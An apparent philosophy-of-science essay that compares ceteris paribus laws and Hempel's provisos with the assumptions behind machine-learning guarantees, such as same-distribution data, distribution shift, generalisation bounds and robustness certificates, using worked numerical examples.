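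Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) point out in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* that the list of obstacles to thermal expansion is endless only in everyday language. In the language of physics, the formula is exactly true if no external stresses act on the surface of the bar, a condition that covers hammers, casings and all other such obstacles. They also deny that the formula is a law, because physicists derive it from laws together with an assumption about the particular bar.

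Earman and Roberts do not accept that agreement among experts is enough to settle what counts as interference. Astrologers also claim to know, without being able to explain it fully, when a person's time of birth affects their character. A scientific community could quietly change its mind about what counts as interference as new data come in, and Earman and Roberts argue that nobody can rule this out unless the law's content is clear before the test. They also reject the comparison with rules, because "this apple is red" has no hidden exceptions even though nobody can write down everything a person must know to understand it.

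Economics and psychology have generalisations with open-ended exceptions, but Earman and Roberts deny that these are laws. They prefer precise statistical claims about a stated population. Earman and colleagues treat "other things being equal, smoking causes cancer" as shorthand for many such findings, for example that smokers have a higher rate of lung cancer than non-smokers. Adding the hedged statement to these findings yields no further testable prediction.

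Eliot (2011), in *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, argues against separating the two problems so sharply, since he sees them as a single cluster of closely related problems. He agrees that Hempel's discussion departs from the problem of empty laws, but his reason is that it entangles provisos with scepticism. For example, to predict the motion of a double star, Hempel requires the absence even of "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences", which no observation could establish.

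### Kinds of clause

The Latin phrase "ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal", but philosophers use it for several different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) draws two distinctions.

A comparative clause requires other factors to stay the same, whatever they are. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely if the road, the weather and the driver's experience do not change. An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. Planets move in ellipses if no force except the sun's gravity acts on them.

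An exclusive clause is definite if someone can write out what it excludes, as in the planetary case, and indefinite otherwise. The clause implied in "Birds can fly" is indefinite because the list of exceptions, such as penguins, broken wings and oil spills, has no end. The dilemma between falsity and emptiness arises mainly for indefinite clauses.

All these works are about the natural and social sciences. None applies the argument to guarantees for learned models, so the parallels that follow are an interpretation, not an established position. The nearest precedent is Kowalenko's proposal, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, to replace a law's open-ended clause with conditions from the regression model (a formula that predicts one quantity from others) that researchers used to analyse their data. By the standard of Earman and Roberts, a clause that someone can write out this way is no longer a problem,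 because it can become part of the statement.

The table sorts some conditions of learning guarantees by the type of clause they most resemble.

| Condition | Nearest type of clause | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in testing and use | Comparative | Cases of every kind stay as common as they were |
| Covariate shift | Comparative | The inputs may change, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same |
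| Fresh test examples | Exclusive, definite | No test example was in the training data |
| Perturbation set of a certificate | Exclusive, definite | No alteration is larger than ε |
| "Normal operating conditions" | Exclusive, indefinite | Nothing unusual interferes |

Theorems contain conditions of the first four kinds. The last kind appears in product descriptions and summaries, often in place of the others.

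### When a model fails

Suppose a model with a 6.2% limit on its risk is wrong on 15% of cases at a new hospital. This does not refute Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the limit with 95% confidence only if certain conditions hold. Either the test sample was among the 5% that give too low a limit, or the hospital does not meet the conditions. Earman and Roberts make a similar point about physics, arguing that only the application of its strict laws is conditional.

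The parallel is imperfect because a law of physics makes a claim about the world that observations can refute, and a theorem of probability does not. Proofs can contain mistakes, as in the case of Than and Phan's bound for ImageNet models, but people find them by examining the argument. A claim about actual patients, such as "this model is wrong in at most 6.2% of cases", therefore depends on premises that the theorem does not supply. The guarantees that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend also depend on such premises, because they are relative to a class of models and the user must have reasons to think that the class contains a good one.

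Earman and Roberts's advice to prefer precise statistical claims applies well to learned models. For example, someone could check the claim "The model's error rate on records from this archive is at most 6.2%" by testing the model on the whole archive. No error rate at another hospital would contradict the more general-sounding claim "Other things being equal, the model's error rate is at most 6.2%" unless someone said which other things must be equal.

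A developer can always explain a failure by saying that the new data were "out of distribution". Raginsky and Recht object to this habit, and Hempel discusses the same move in science. If scientists could blame every failed prediction on some unspecified disturbance, their theories would no longer predict anything. He considers the explanation legitimate when adding the suspected disturbance to the description leads to correct predictions. The explanation that invoked Neptune met this standard, because astronomers then found the planet.

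Engstrom and colleagues also came fairly close to meeting this requirement. They traced most of the accuracy lost on the rebuilt ImageNet test set to how Recht and colleagues had selected its photographs, which explains the loss in a way that calling the photographs "out of distribution" would not.

### "Same distribution" and "no other forces"

The condition that the test data and the data in use have the same distribution resembles the proviso, when calculating a planet's orbit from gravity, that no other forces act on the planet. Both are assumptions that a description leaves out nothing relevant. A hospital that relies on a model's test results, for example, assumes that the mix of cases in the test matches the mix it will see, in every respect that affects the model's errors.

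Both conditions can be stated briefly, but checking them has no end. Hempel found that a theory of gravity can express the absence of all other influences, because Newton's second law concerns the total force. The proviso is then that the total force on each body equals the gravitational force. But a physicist who calculates the total force must again assume that the calculation includes every influence.

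A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng does something similar for samples. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, use it in arguing that researchers should often think about finite populations instead of distributions. A population might be all the patients a hospital treats over ten years. Let N be the size of the population, n the size of the sample and σ the standard deviation of the model's loss across the population. Let ρ be the correlation, across the population, between being in the sample and having a high loss. The average loss in the sample then differs from the average loss in the population by exactly

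|ρ| · σ · √((N − n) / n).

Suppose a model is wrong about 6% of a million patients, so σ is 0.24, and the sample contains 10,000 of them. If the patients it gets wrong are slightly less likely to be in the sample, with a correlation of −0.005, the measured error is 1.2 percentage points too low, which is as large as Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 examples. A correlation of −0.02 makes the measured error 4.7 points too low.

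"The correlation is zero" thus covers every way selection could have distorted the result, just as one statement about the total force covers every other influence. The same difficulty also arises, because to calculate ρ the hospital needs the model's loss on every patient in the population, which would let it calculate the error rate directly.

Probability does not remove the need for such conditions. Hempel considered whether scientists could replace the proviso with a weaker claim, such as that magnets probably line up. But he argued that the theory of magnetism contains no information on how often draughts or other magnetic fields occur, so scientists cannot derive the probability from it. Similarly, the 95% in a generalisation bound accounts for unlucky samples from the old distribution, but not for the chance that the hospital buys a new scanner.

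The condition "independent draws from one distribution" also resembles Hempel's provisos in using theoretical terms. Hempel argued that observational terms alone are generally not enough to express provisos, which is why the calculating device needs a manual written in theoretical terms. Similarly, a file of patient records contains ages, images and diagnoses, but it has no entry for whether the records are independent draws.

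Höltgen and Williamson go further and argue that true data distributions do not exist, although the idea is a useful idealisation for things like gambling devices. Suppose only three of several million borrowers share a certain favourable profile, and two of them default. If the distribution is the record of the whole population, the "true" probability of default for this profile is 2/3. One more borrower would change it to 1/2 or 3/4, so a bank would be foolish to refuse loans on the basis of that figure.

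If there is no real distribution that patients come from, the condition "the new patients come from the same distribution" has a problem that Hempel noticed in discarded theories. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. A prediction from that theory would need the proviso that nothing else affects the release of phlogiston, but since phlogiston does not exist, there is no proper proviso of this kind to satisfy. Someone who regards distributions as idealisations can avoid this conclusion, but must then explain when the idealisation is good enough.

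Höltgen and Williamson also show that a bound can do without a distribution. Take a fixed set of cases and consider every way of choosing n of them for training, with at least n left over. Let h be the VC dimension of a class of models, which is the largest number of inputs to which the models can assign every possible combination of labels. The share of choices for which some model's error rates on the two parts differ by more than ε is less than

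9 · (2n)^h / h! · e^(−ε²n/4).

For models that classify a patient as ill if a laboratory reading is below some cut-off, h is 1. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, fewer than three in a million choices of training set are misleading. This result only counts choices, so it requires no probability. But a developer who wants to conclude that the actual training set is not misleading must still assume something about how people chose it. That assumption concerns a real procedure, so it is easier to investigate than one about an unseen distribution.

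### The dilemma for distribution shift

A developer who doubts that two hospitals have the same distribution faces something like Lange's dilemma. If the developer quotes the 6.2% limit for the new hospital with no allowance for shift, the claim is likely to be wrong. The developer could instead say that the limit holds unless the data have shifted in a way that matters. But if a shift "matters" whenever it pushes the error rate above 6.2%, the claim is empty, as a law would be if its proviso excluded every case in which the law fails.

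As a third option, the developer can allow for any shift up to a stated total variation distance d and add d to the limit. Laws with indefinite clauses don't offer this option.

| Allowed distance d | Limit on the risk in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 36.2% |
| 0.5 | 56.2% |
| 0.94 or more | 100% (vacuous) |

Every row is a definite claim, so the main complaint of Earman and Roberts does not apply. But a larger distance, which is safer to assume, gives a less useful limit. At 0.5, the guarantee is already worse than guessing between two equally common classes. A vacuous bound also differs from Lange's hedged law, which excludes nothing because its exceptions have no fixed content. The bound's conditions are clear, and only its conclusion is useless.

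In *Beyond Generalization* (2023), the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on something else, the modifier. In the table, the target is the error rate and the modifier is the distribution of patients. For a certificate, the target is the model's answer and the modifier is the image. By this definition, the claim that a model is "robust" is incomplete unless it names the target, the modifier and the permitted changes, much like a law with an indefinite clause.

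Lange would rely on experts' shared understanding to decide which shifts matter. Physicists seldom have trouble telling whether someone is hammering on a bar, and radiologists can probably agree that a scanner that leaves marks on its images is a disturbance. But this approach works less well for the distribution as a whole. Even researchers who tried to copy ImageNet's distribution did not manage it.

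His point about purposes applies more easily here. The importance of a light blow to the bar depends on what the bar is for. Similarly, under Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor, whether fog on a photograph counts as a harmful shift depends partly on the tolerance the operator chooses.

### A condition that researchers had overlooked

Learning theorists usually know that they are assuming i.i.d. data, even when they leave the assumption out of a theorem. The assumption of exact arithmetic is closer to what Hempel meant by a proviso. Most robustness proofs relied on it without mentioning it, and it drew attention when networks were run and gave answers that a verifier had ruled out.

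Hempel's example of such a discovery is Röntgen's finding that a photographic plate had blackened even though it was in a closed drawer. Physicists responded by recognising a new kind of radiation. Nobody could have listed "no radiation of this kind" among the conditions of an earlier experiment. Hempel suggests that in normal periods, scientists look only for disturbances that an accepted theory already recognises as relevant. Something similar may explain why rounding went unnoticed in robustness research. Numerical analysts had studied it for decades, but the theory of adversarial examples did not include it.

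Stating the missing condition still leaves the list incomplete. Even Murray's stricter check assumes standard rounding rules. A physicist faces the same problem when trying to ensure that a calculation of the total force includes every force.

This case also fits Earman and Roberts's reading. The claim that the deployed program behaves like the ideal network in the proof is a condition for applying the result, and even a careful proof cannot establish it.

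### Where the comparison breaks down

The mathematical part of a guarantee has a complete list of conditions. For example, we can list everything Hoeffding's inequality assumes by going through its proof, which we can't do for a generalisation like "birds can fly". Any open-ended conditions on a guarantee must therefore come from applying it.

Some guarantees need no assumption about the world beyond the data in hand. In *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), a discussion on a statistics blog, one participant imagines a clustering algorithm that takes at most n² steps on any dataset of size n and achieves an objective value at most 1.5 times the minimum. Someone replies, accepting the example but pointing out that guarantees in statistics and machine learning are typically about the accuracy of estimates or predictions, and that such guarantees depend on a model.

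Hempel makes a similar distinction in physics. Calculating the gravitational attraction between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them needs no proviso, but calculating how they will accelerate does, because other forces may act on them. The deterministic bound that Raginsky and Recht describe for leaving out one example at a time is like the first calculation, and extending it to the next patient is like the second.

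Successful theories also have a record that most guarantees lack. Newton's mechanics had worked so well for so long that an undiscovered planet was a reasonable explanation for the motion of Uranus. The physicist Robert Millikan's claim that every electric charge is a multiple of one smallest charge had a different kind of record. Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges from similar experiments, which Millikan blamed on disturbances such as dust on the oil drops, evaporation and weak batteries. Ehrenhaft tried hard to exclude these and still got deviating results, and nobody ever fully determined why. According to Hempel, Millikan's view prevailed because it held up in quite different applications, while other physicists could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's findings.

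A newly trained model has no such history, and even a widely used one may have a mixed record, like the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm. When such a model fails, its past results give little reason to blame an unusual disturbance rather than the model. But general practices can have a record. The Kaggle competitions, for example, give some reason to trust scores on reused test data elsewhere.

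A claim about future cases based on such a record must specify which cases it covers. Earman and Roberts accept "near-laws", which have exceptions but are approximately true in most of their intended applications, provided that "most" has a definite meaning. The laws of heat meet this requirement because physicists can show that the microscopic states that would permanently violate them are a negligible share of all possible states. "The model works at most hospitals" would need a defined population of hospitals and a fair sample from it. The sepsis study covered four health systems. Even if researchers had drawn these at random, Hoeffding's margin for four independent results, each between 0 and 1, would be 61 percentage points at 95% confidence.

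The main advantage of learning guarantees over many laws is that people can make some of the conditions hold without knowing what might interfere. Hempel notes that when experimenters shield an apparatus from outside influences, they choose the shielding in light of what they already know, so it may not protect against influences they have never heard of. Random sampling requires no such knowledge. If a hospital uses random numbers to choose 10,000 of its million patients, the correlation ρ between being in the sample and having a high loss is typically about 0.001 in size, whatever causes the model's mistakes. In the earlier example, the measured error would then typically be off by about a quarter of a percentage point. The random noise in randomised smoothing has the same advantage.

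Scientists use randomisation to test comparative laws in the same way. They split a group of people at random, change one factor in one half and compare the results. Apart from chance differences, the two halves are alike in everything else, including factors that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such an experiment strongly supports the law only for the population the sample came from. To support it more widely, scientists must repeat the experiment in populations where the other factors differ.
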